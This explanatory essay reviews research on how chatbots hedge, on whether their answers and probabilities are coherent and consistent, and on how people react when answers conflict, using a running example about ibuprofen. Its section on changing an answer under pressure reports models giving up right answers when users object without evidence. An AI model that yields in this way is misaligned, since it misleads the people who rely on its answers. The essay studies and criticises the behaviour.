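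Heeding a false alarm had little downside in this study because people could respond by asking the AI to check, which may have made them more willing to withhold acceptance. They also knew that their choices would not affect the puzzle. The table's column for an AI that is right 90% of the time is an even rougher estimate. If hedges fell only on errors, such an AI would hedge rarely, so people would probably accept more right moves than the table implies.

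Unlike either set of hedges, the descriptions reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points while leaving acceptance of right moves almost unchanged. A description can help even when the AI hasn't detected its own error, because it only has to state what the AI has done in enough detail for the person to notice a mismatch. Similarly, "fine for a single tablet if your kidneys are healthy" would let the man with the headache spot a problem that "probably fine" hides.

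### Whether hedges make people check

If a hedge on a correct answer prompts someone to check it instead of rejecting it, that person loses some time but not the right answer. Kim and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that hedges prompt checking. With first-person hedges, participants said they had done their own web search for 34% of the hedged replies and 23% of the unhedged ones. They said they had relied on the AI's answer for 57% of the hedged replies and 73% of the unhedged ones. One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google". These are self-reports, and the logs show no increase in clicks on the sources the system had linked. People who saw impersonal hedges spent about 23 seconds longer on the hedged replies.

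People who can't check an AI's advice can use a hedge only to discount that advice. This may be why *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025) reports a different result. In the study, 156 people played Codenames, a game of guessing which words on a board a one-word clue refers to, with advice from a language model that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty scored best on trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the advice was accurate. The paper recommends "balanced expressions of uncertainty", but its medium level was plain text, with neither hedges nor claims to be sure. The result therefore supports giving advice plainly more than it supports hedging it moderately. It is also consistent with the fact that expressed doubt can't help players choose between good and bad suggestions unless it tracks the accuracy of the advice.

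A more detailed display of uncertainty might help people decide what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared four groups of 48 people. Three groups each saw a different display of uncertainty, and the fourth saw none. The eight medical questions resembled those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and the AI was again right on half. One display gave a single percentage for the whole answer. Another was a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The third shaded individual words in red, using darker shades for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

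| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. The shaded words made them agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Because half the answers were wrong, the gains from agreeing with right answers were cancelled out by the losses from agreeing with wrong ones. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same reactions would have raised accuracy by about 5 points, making the display look successful without helping anyone find the mistakes. Some participants found that the shading drew their attention to doubtful parts of an answer, and others called it "visual noise".

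The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and they searched the web less. They also said more often that they had relied on the AI. They seem to have examined the diagram instead of outside sources, as though information from the AI about its own uncertainty were an independent check. They ended up no more accurate, although they chose better when to search. They searched on 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, whereas people without a display showed no significant difference between the two.

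Participants may have found the questions too hard even with a search engine. One reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The percentages came from prompting the model to rate its confidence, while the shading came from its word probabilities, and the researchers did not calibrate either. The study shows that more detail is not automatically better, but it cannot show which level would work best with accurate figures.

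Outside experiments, hedges seem to prompt only a little more checking. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. They used lists of words and phrases to find answers that expressed uncertainty, and compared what users wrote next, allowing for topic, model, answer length and place in the conversation.

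After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who simply carried on was 1.10 times as high as after other answers. The ratio of users who disputed the answer to those who carried on was 1.04 times as high. If 10 user replies in 100 were normally requests for support, about 11 would be after an uncertain answer. When an answer explicitly suggested checking it, the two ratios were 1.23 and 1.24 times as high, respectively.

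The pattern was clearer when people wanted technical help. There, uncertain wording went with slightly more requests for support (1.08) and fewer disputes (0.86). Perhaps someone fixing a computer treats "it may be the driver" as a suggestion to investigate, but the data can't show why people responded as they did.

These are associations, and they may understate or overstate the effect of hedging. Models probably hedge more on difficult questions, which people might query anyway, but the records don't include any checking that users did elsewhere. Wording seems to predict little by itself. The topic, the purpose of the request and the point reached in the conversation predicted users' reactions better than the features of the answer did, though neither set of factors predicted them well. Checking and disputing were also concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations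 with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned the chatbot in about 70% or more of their replies.

### Whether hedging costs trust

Kim and colleagues' results partly support the worry that a chatbot will lose users if it keeps hedging. People who saw first-person hedges rated their intention to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, significantly lower than the 3.25 among those who saw none. One participant called the system "very non-committal" and felt unable to trust it. Yet the two groups gave the system nearly the same combined score for competence, honesty and good intentions (3.86 and 3.90).

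The separate questions behind these scores suggest what people were reacting to:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is competent and effective in answering questions | 4.06 | 3.83 | 3.98 |
| It is honest | 3.80 | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| I can always rely on it to find information | 3.46 | 2.97 | 3.32 |
| I would feel comfortable acting on its information | 3.47 | 3.30 | 3.74 |

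When the system hedged in the first person, people were less inclined to rely on it and may have thought it slightly less competent, but they did not think it less honest. The differences in perceived competence and honesty are small, and the paper does not test them individually, so they are only hints. Still, they are what one would expect if people took the hedges literally, because someone who says "I'm not sure" is admitting a gap in knowledge, which gives people a reason to ask someone else but no reason to suspect a lie.

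A loss of trust is also not necessarily a bad result. This system was right half the time and people did better without it, so those who became less willing to use it had drawn the correct conclusion. If a system were right 95% of the time, the same drop in trust would drive people away from a good source. The experiment doesn't show whether the drop would be as large in that case, since a system with so few errors would have less reason to hedge on half its answers.

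Impersonal hedges did not reduce people's intention to use the system, which at 3.36 was significantly higher than with first-person hedges. The reason may be that people interpreted the two kinds of hedge differently. When asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the limits of the AI itself, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. A company that wanted to appear candid without losing users might therefore prefer "It's not clear", although the evidence that this wording protects users from mistakes is weaker than the evidence for first-person hedges.

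Averages may also hide opposite reactions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke in which science news stories either disclosed uncertainty or didn't. Disclosure had no overall effect. But readers who said they liked to hear about uncertainty trusted the scientists more when the story disclosed it, while those who disliked it found the story less credible when an outside scientist raised the doubt. If people respond to chatbots similarly, a hedge could raise some users' trust and lower others', and a study that reported only the average would find no effect.

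## When differing answers come from one coherent view

The chatbot told the man with the headache that an occasional ibuprofen is probably fine, and a week later it told him that people on lisinopril should generally avoid the drug. Before he trusts the chatbot less because its answers differ, he needs to know whether both could have come from the same view.

### Three kinds of consistency

Statements are logically consistent if they could all be true at once. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, so that the chances of rain and no rain, for example, add up to 100%. A chatbot has response consistency if it gives compatible answers when someone repeats or rewords a question. Each of these properties can hold without the others.

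A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance and a dry day a 40% chance is incoherent, because the figures add up to 110%. But if asked for yes-or-no answers, she will say that it will rain and that it won't stay dry, and those two answers are logically consistent.

Coherent probabilities can also lead to inconsistent statements. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Someone who flatly states whatever she is at least 95% sure of will say that each ticket will lose, and also that one will win. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. A chatbot that leaves out its hedges has a similar problem. If it makes ten unrelated claims that each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It could coherently add that at least one is probably wrong, although this would look like a contradiction.

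A chatbot that always answers "yes" when asked whether a shop is open on Sundays, and also when asked whether it is closed, has perfect response consistency but contradicts itself. Conversely, a person with coherent probabilities could toss a coin to decide which possibility to mention, so her answers would vary even though her view stayed the same.

Coherence and consistency don't make an answer true. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. She could also repeat the forecast every day without contradicting herself.

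### How one view can produce different answers

Sometimes two answers differ only in wording. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 60% can tell one friend "It will probably rain" and another "A dry day wouldn't surprise me". Both are reasonable ways to describe that estimate, which leaves a 40% chance of a dry day, even though they seem to point in opposite directions.

Advice can differ because people's circumstances differ. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 10% can tell a couple to hire a tent for their wedding and tell a cyclist not to bother with a raincoat. If rain would cost the couple $10,000 and a tent costs $500, their expected loss without a tent is $1,000, so the tent is worth it. The cyclist would only get wet. A chatbot could also discourage ibuprofen for someone with kidney disease and allow it for someone with healthy kidneys. But chatbots often answer without asking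 about such details. The man's two replies may both have been right under different assumptions about how often he takes ibuprofen, but he could have seen this only if the replies had stated those assumptions.

After new evidence, changing an answer can be the only coherent response, even though repeating the old answer would be more consistent. Suppose the forecaster puts the odds of rain at 60 to 40, then sees a barometer reading that is three times as common before dry days as before wet ones. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities, she should multiply the dry side of the odds by three. The odds become 60 to 120, so the chance of rain falls to 33%, and her answer changes from "It will probably rain" to "It will probably stay dry".

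Answers can also differ in their level of detail. If a chatbot dates a song to 1964 in one conversation and to "the 1960s" in another, both can be true, and the vaguer answer may be better if the model is unsure of the year. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, give the example of a model whose sampled answers differ on the day and month of Albert Einstein's birth but all fall in 1879. The model could give only the year. Readers would learn more about the doubt from that than from a hedge like "probably March 10, 1879", where they can't tell whether the day, the month or the year is uncertain.

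Ellinger and Groh trained four open models to answer this way. They asked each model 20 times when and where well-known people were born and died, and found the most detailed answer that at least 16 of the replies shared. They then trained the model to give that answer, or to say "I don't know" if the replies had too little in common. Before training, one small model, Ministral 3 3B, got 38% of the dates right, or 75% if the researchers cut its answers down to the year. After training, it got 70% right, but it did better than the year-only answers on a score that rewards detail and penalises mistakes, because it could still give a full date when its replies agreed on one.

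On other kinds of factual question, all four models became vaguer more often where they had originally been less confident. But the method made the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, do worse on correctness and detail combined for some of these questions, mostly because it gave wrong answers where it had previously declined to answer.

### Random answers from a 70% preference

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and the software picks one at random with those probabilities each time. Someone who asks twice has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance of getting A both times and a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of getting B both times, which leaves a 42% chance that the two answers contradict each other. Even if the model gives A a probability of 95%, two answers will disagree 9.5% of the time, and someone who asks ten times has a 40% chance of seeing at least one answer that differs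 from the rest.

Whether this counts as coherence is debatable. The software makes the probabilities of the possible next words add up to 100% for every model, even one that has learned nothing, so the fact that the 70% and 30% add up to 100% is weak evidence. It does not show that the model would give matching probabilities if someone asked about B instead of A. The flat answers "A" and "B" also contradict each other, and neither conveys a 70% view.

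A coherent speaker also doesn't need to vary her answers. She would be right more often if she always gave the likelier one. If she is 70% sure of A and her confidence is accurate, always saying "A" is right 70% of the time, while randomly saying "A" with 70% probability and "B" with 30% is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. But her listeners would hear the same "A" whether she was 51% or 99% sure. Similarly, a company that made its chatbot always give the likelier answer would remove the visible disagreement without reducing the chatbot's uncertainty, so users would lose a useful warning. The chatbot can avoid this problem by saying "Probably A, but B is quite possible" every time. If the hedge matches its uncertainty, users can also infer how often random answers would have disagreed.

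### Probabilities that don't fit together

Some differing answers cannot come from one coherent view. Andrews and Sarkar asked language models for the chance that a stock's return the next day would fall within various ranges. In one unusually bad case, a model gave a 40.00% chance of a small loss, a 38.33% chance of a small gain, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two.

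To measure such errors, the researchers calculated the guaranteed profit a gambler could make by betting against the model. In this case, she pays 40.00 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if there is a small loss, and 38.33 cents for the same bet on a small gain. She also sells a bet on "a small loss or gain" for 81.67 cents. If either happens, she collects a dollar and pays out a dollar. Otherwise, nobody pays anything. Either way she keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents for each dollar at stake. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

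The most coherent of the 15 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, would have lost an average of 0.2 cents per dollar, which few users would notice. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, would have lost 20 cents, as much as a forecaster who said there was a 70% chance of rain and a 70% chance of no rain.

Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities didn't fit together even though 95% of its answers were identical in all five repeats. Its incoherence increased when the researchers added irrelevant remarks to the question, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and almost disappeared when they asked all 14 questions about a stock in one message. The model could evidently give coherent figures when it saw the related questions together. Training may also help. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites several studies in which training made models'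 probabilities more coherent.

Incoherence can affect yes-or-no answers too. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open model, 160 texts that each fit exactly one of three labels. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. When the model wrote out its probabilities, it rated "yes" more likely than "no" on both questions in 47 of the 480 pairs, and "no" more likely on both in 10. When the researchers instead measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's next word, "no" was more likely on both questions in 196 pairs. Part of the incoherence therefore came from how the researchers obtained the answers. The model also ran without its step-by-step reasoning, so it might do better in ordinary use.

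### Changing an answer under pressure

A chatbot may also reverse its answer because the user seems displeased. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes "unsupported yielding", in which a model abandons a right answer after an objection that contains no new information, from "rational updating", in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. A chatbot that never changed its answers would avoid unsupported yielding, but it also couldn't correct its mistakes.

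An objection without evidence can still be useful if it prompts the model to check its work. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The results depended on how much the models could write before giving their final answer.

| Model and questions | Longest reply (tokens) | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
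|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mixed exam questions | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed exam questions | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

(The two losses are small enough to be due to chance.)

If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, the objection changes accuracy by

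(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

This is positive when *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies to the exam questions, the break-even point is 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. If the model had started with more than 76% of its answers right and reacted the same way, the objection would have lowered its accuracy.

A user cannot tell from a reversal alone whether the new answer is better. On the exam questions with long replies, Qwen3-4B went from wrong to right on 14.7% of all questions and from right to wrong on 9.0%, so 62% of these changes were improvements. For OLMo-2 7B on school science, only 47% were. An apology doesn't reliably mean the answer has changed, either. OLMo-2 7B began most of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but kept most of its right answers.

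Lee's models are far smaller than the leading ones. Huang and Zhang (2026) tested leading models in a similar way in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed conversations with eleven commercial models, with and without a user's objection, and subtracted the reversal rate without the objection from the rate with it. On 240 short moral cases, a fairly confident opposing opinion increased reversals by 38 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 25 for Claude Sonnet 5, but had no visible effect on Claude Opus 5. A mild challenge that didn't state an opinion changed the reversal rate by less than 5 points for GPT-5 mini and Sonnet 5, but by 22 for Claude Haiku 4.5. So a model that keeps its answer under one form of pressure may reverse it under another.

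Pressure had much more effect on cases where the model's verdicts already varied. Huang and Zhang had sampled each model's verdict on each case 21 times beforehand. When the user stated an opposing opinion, reversals increased by about 40 points more where these verdicts were clearly split than where all 21 agreed. Many reversals therefore reflect uncertainty that predated the user's objection. This doesn't excuse them, because an undecided model should express that uncertainty instead of adopting the user's view. Even where its verdicts had been unanimous, Sonnet 5 reversed itself in a further 17.5% of replays.

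Another person's opinion might count as weak evidence on a moral question, but it shouldn't on an arithmetic problem. When Huang and Zhang tested models on arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work.

A model can also be overconfident in its first answer and still be too easily swayed by criticism. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview departed from Bayes' theorem in two ways. The models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and they gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice.

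### Checks that a user can make

Users can't see a model's probabilities, but they can repeat some of the researchers' checks by hand. Starting a new conversation each time works best, because a model may repeat an earlier answer from the same conversation.

| What to do | What a coherent view would produce | What suggests a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a situation in which both answers would be true | The answers differ only in wording, assumptions or detail | No situation fits both |
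| Ask again several times, with all the relevant details | The answers agree once the details are fixed | The answers still conflict |
| Ask if a claim is true and, separately, if it is false | One "yes" and one "no", or percentages that add up to about 100 | The same answer to both, or percentages that add up to much more or less |
| Object without giving a reason, once from each side | The chatbot keeps its answer or finds a specific mistake | The answer follows whichever side the user takes |
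| Add a relevant fact, then an irrelevant one | Only the relevant fact changes the answer | The irrelevant fact changes it |

The man could ask five times whether one ordinary dose of ibuprofen is safe, stating each time that he takes lisinopril and has healthy kidneys. If the chatbot says yes each time but advises against taking ibuprofen every day, its original replies probably rested on different assumptions. If the five answers conflict, the chatbot has no settled answer, though it could be expressing honest doubt badly. Five matching answers don't rule out doubt, since a model that gives one answer 70% of the time will repeat it five times in a row 17% of the time. None of these checks can show that an answer is true, so he would still have reason to ring the pharmacist.

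A user can test whether the supposed reason for the differing answers, such as the dose, changes the answer in a new conversation. Asking the chatbot to explain the difference is a weaker check, because a language model can plausibly reconcile almost any two statements.

### How consistent current models are

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, took 270 requests for advice on digital security and privacy from real conversations and gave each one ten times to each of five models. A program compared the relevant passages in all 45 pairs of each model's replies and scored how well they supported each other. If the average score was above 0.5, the researchers counted the request as consistently answered.

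| Model | Requests answered consistently | Average quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

These figures may overstate how consistent a user would find the models, because the threshold is lenient. If a model answers A seven times out of ten and B three times, 21 of the 45 pairs of replies disagree. Scoring each agreeing pair 1 and each disagreeing pair 0 gives an average of 0.53, so the request would count as consistently answered.

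Whether two answers contradict each other is a poor guide to how much their differences matter in practice. Claude Opus 4.7 said in one reply that HTTPS, the secure connection shown by a padlock in a browser, guarantees both that the connection is encrypted and that the site controls its web address. In another, it said HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Those statements contradict each other, but a user who read either reply would learn that a padlock doesn't make a site safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same default file permissions for Linux in two replies, but only one added stricter settings for private data. Both replies can be true, yet someone who saw only the shorter one might leave private files less protected.

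*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reported a stricter test, which required models to be right every time. The test has 136 groups of four similar questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the same five averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

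A model that was right 97% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The real models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Asking again would have exposed only the inconsistent mistakes. The questions were also unusually hard for models, because the researchers had kept only those that at least one model had failed. Individuals who tried one question from each group got 91% right.

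A model can respond perfectly consistently and still express the wrong degree of doubt. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 estimates of a risk, such as a flood or a severe drug reaction. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether it used stronger phrases for larger numbers. They call this calibration, but it requires only that the phrases come in the right order.

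GPT-5.4 chose the same phrases in all ten repeats, for a perfect consistency score of 1.0. It scored 0.96 for describing how likely the event was, but only 0.37 for describing how certain the estimate was. Like the other models, it mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimate was as firm as one based on 50 cases or on 950. Giving the models these numbers directly didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words. With another measure of certainty, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. A user who got "somewhat certain" ten times in a row might think the chatbot had carefully assessed the evidence, when it would have said much the same about far weaker evidence.

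### "It contradicted itself, so it cannot be trusted"

This argument needs four premises:

1. The two answers cannot both be true.
2. If they cannot both be true, at least one is wrong.
3. A mistake of this kind shows that the chatbot's other answers are unreliable.
4. People should not trust a source that is unreliable in this way.

The first premise is false for many pairs of answers that look contradictory, including, quite possibly, the two replies about ibuprofen.

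The second premise is true by definition. If two answers really contradict each other, at most one is right, so someone who picks one at random has at most a 50% chance of being right, however good the chatbot is on other subjects. That person should not act on either answer without some other reason to prefer it.

The third premise is the weakest, because a model can get one question wrong and still answer very similar ones correctly. When one of the twelve best models in Kelly and colleagues' test made a mistake in a group of four similar questions, it usually got only one of the four wrong. If one mistake is such weak evidence of mistakes on nearly identical questions, it should be even weaker evidence of mistakes on unrelated ones. Frequent contradictions may be a better sign of unreliability, since the more coherent models in Andrews and Sarkar's comparison of 15 were generally also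 more accurate. But in the security study, Llama 4 answered the most requests consistently and gave the worst advice, so users can't choose a chatbot by consistency alone.

The cause of the contradiction also matters for this premise. If the chatbot chose at random between two answers it rated almost equally likely, the user has learned mainly that it is unsure about that question. If it changed its answer because she was annoyed, she has reason to doubt any other answer it gave after she revealed what she wanted to hear.

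How far to rely on a chatbot depends on the stakes and on what else the user could consult, whereas the fourth premise treats trust as all or nothing. The man can ring a pharmacist, so he can reasonably refuse to rely on the chatbot for this question and still use it for others.

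## How people react when they see answers conflict

Most people see only one answer to each question, so they never find out whether the chatbot would contradict itself if asked again. The man with the headache saw two answers only because he asked twice. Researchers who study reactions to conflicting answers usually show people several at once.

### One, two or three answers

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, first looked at how ChatGPT's answers vary. They asked it 20 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, asked each again, and followed up by rewording the question or asking "Is it a correct answer?" They found five types of inconsistency in the resulting 60 pairs of answers. The examples below apply these types to ibuprofen.

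| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Different main answer, with different supporting details | One reply says ibuprofen is fine and the other says to avoid it |
| Different amount of detail | Both say to avoid it, but one gives one reason and the other gives three |
| Different details | Both say to avoid it, but one mentions the kidneys and the other blood pressure |
| One answer expands on a detail | Both mention the kidneys, but only one explains how ibuprofen affects them |
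| Different wording | Both give the same advice and reasons in other words |

Differences in wording were the most common. The researchers built their experiment around differences in the main answer because they expected those to affect people's opinion of the AI most.

The 252 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, answered the question "Which country in Europe has the most Nobel Laureates in science?" They then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany, with supporting details edited to match. Some sets contained conflicting passages, while others contained passages that differed only in wording. Participants then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale. They could not search the web.

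People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI 0.16 standard deviations lower (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23), a small effect that appeared with both two and three passages. One participant asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" But another thought "the reasoning behind it seemed sound".

Conflict was also associated with better comprehension, by 0.13 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.20), but this result is less certain. Average comprehension was about the same whether or not the passages conflicted, until the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were right. That adjustment is hard to interpret because a set of passages conflicted exactly when some were right and some were wrong, so no regression can fully separate the effect of conflict from the effect of that mixture.

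The comprehension score also partly measured whether people reached the right answer, since they scored higher when more of their passages were correct. The third question is a better test of careful reading because its answer was the same in every passage, and conflict had no significant effect on scores for that question. Analysing the groups separately, the researchers found that conflict improved overall comprehension with two passages but not with three. They suggest that three passages were too much to read closely and that people often went with the majority.

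The experiment also measured how often people switched from their first answer to the AI's. The table combines the paper's counts for people who initially disagreed with the AI's only answer or its majority answer. It excludes pairs of conflicting answers because they have no majority.

| What people read | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one |
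|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, one disagreeing with the other two | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, people almost always followed them, even if their own initial answer had been right. When one passage disagreed with the others, people were more independent. This protected them from a wrong majority, but it made them less willing to learn from a correct one by about the same amount. The groups were small, so the true effects could differ considerably.

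### Why a conflict can lower trust and still help

If two answers really conflict, at least one is wrong. That gives people a reason to think less of the chatbot, and a reason not to accept whichever answer they read first. A participant in Lee and colleagues' study said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

A second answer can also show someone the right answer when the first was wrong. In the earlier example, a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. If the more common answer is right, someone who sees one answer has a 30% chance of getting the wrong one. With two answers, the chance of seeing only the wrong answer falls to 9%, and the chance of seeing both answers is 42%.

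Seeing both answers doesn't by itself make people more accurate. If they choose at random whenever the answers conflict, they will be right in the 49% of cases where both answers are right and in half of the 42% where only one is. That adds up to 70%, the same as if they had seen one answer. They do better only if they choose better than chance or look it up. Lee and colleagues' participants couldn't look it up, and some chose the passage that seemed "more logical", was more "fluent" or fitted what they already believed. Fluency is a poor guide, since a chatbot's mistakes are usually just as fluent. People also did worse on the main question when the first passage was wrong.

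The researchers resampled their data to estimate how the results would change for AI models that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. Comprehension was better with two passages than with one at every accuracy level, and the advantage grew as accuracy rose. Conflict can't explain that growth, because more accurate models give conflicting answers less often, and at 98% accuracy only about 4% of pairs would conflict. Reading the same answer twice in different words may have helped people remember it. Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend showing one answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate.

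### When several AIs disagree

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied conflict between different AIs rather than between one AI's repeated answers. Participants in Japan read short profiles of people and predicted facts about them, such as whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. They made a first guess, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer. The AIs were simple prediction programs, each right on 70% of the cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

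With three AIs, a single dissenter had a large effect. On the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it 60% of the time when two AIs were wrong and one dissented, but only 21% of the time when all three were wrong. People who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 46% of the time when two AIs were right and one dissented, and 90% of the time when all three were right. The other two tasks, about reoffending and speed dating, showed the same pattern. As with the Nobel question, disagreement made people rely less on AI answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

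Relying less on a divided panel is reasonable. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time, and a two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time. But these programs learned from the same data, so they probably shared many mistakes, which made their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among independent advisers. Agreement among repeated answers from one chatbot is weaker evidence for the same reason.

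On two of the three tasks, people who consulted three AIs were more accurate than those who consulted one. On the income task, they got 73.7% right, compared with 70.6% for people who consulted one. Consulting five AIs brought no further benefit. When the five split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve people's first guesses on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but a narrow majority may also have provided little useful information.

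### Ten answers and no detectable change in trust

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, found that showing people several answers side by side did not significantly affect trust. Each of their 19 participants considered one question and saw a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and another ten with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. After each display, participants filled in questionnaires on trust, mental effort and how human the system seemed, and none of these ratings differed significantly between displays.

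| | Lee and colleagues | Swoopes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 252 online workers, each seeing one set of passages | 19 people at a university, almost all graduate students, each seeing all three displays |
| Task | The same factual question for everyone | One of four questions: two factual, one logic puzzle and one request for advice |
| Display | One to three edited passages | One answer or ten |
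| Main comparison | Conflicting passages with agreeing ones | Ten answers with one, whether or not the ten agreed |
| Measure | One rating of the AI's capacity | A questionnaire covering five aspects of trust |

The sample could easily have been too small to detect an effect as small as the one Lee and colleagues found. Many participants were also studying computer science, so varying answers may have surprised them less.

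The difference in what the two studies compared may matter even more. Ten answers that agree could raise trust while ten that conflict lower it, so an average over both would show little change. The interviews fit this explanation. One participant whose ten answers agreed that Jupiter is denser than Saturn said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another, who saw conflicting solutions to the logic puzzle, said the model "has no idea what it's talking about".

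Some participants took variety as a good sign. One who saw ten accounts of who invented the light bulb thought the extra facts showed that the system was "really knowledgeable", even though some might be false. Another, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, said more answers increased their trust because they could always find something they approved of. Picking an answer for that reason is a bad way to choose a drug dose, though it may work for personal choices such as a hobby.

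The logic puzzle shows why agreement between answers is an unreliable check. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Only Clarissa can have an elder brother, but eight of the ten answers printed in the paper begin by naming Keira, so someone who trusted the majority would have been wrong. Some of the eight go on to contradict themselves by saying that Keira's brother must be younger, so a careful reader could have found the mistake.

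### Noticing inconsistency and losing trust

In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* (Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy, 2026), 31 graduate students answered verbal reasoning questions with help from a chatbot that was actually researchers sending prepared replies. Every student saw replies in four styles: short bullet points with emoji, long explanations, badly organised lists and vague guidance.

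Students who reported noticing more inconsistencies also reported more damage to their trust (a correlation of 0.617). Both measures had almost no correlation with the share of questions the students got right (0.068 for noticing inconsistencies and 0.125 for damage to trust).

The first correlation is partly built into the survey. The trust question was "Did inconsistencies in the AI's responses affect your trust in the information provided?" Someone who noticed no inconsistencies would naturally answer "none at all", even if they distrusted the chatbot for other reasons. On average, the students said they had rarely noticed inconsistencies (1.97 out of 5) but reported a moderate effect on their trust (3.35), so some may have been describing how inconsistency *would* affect them.

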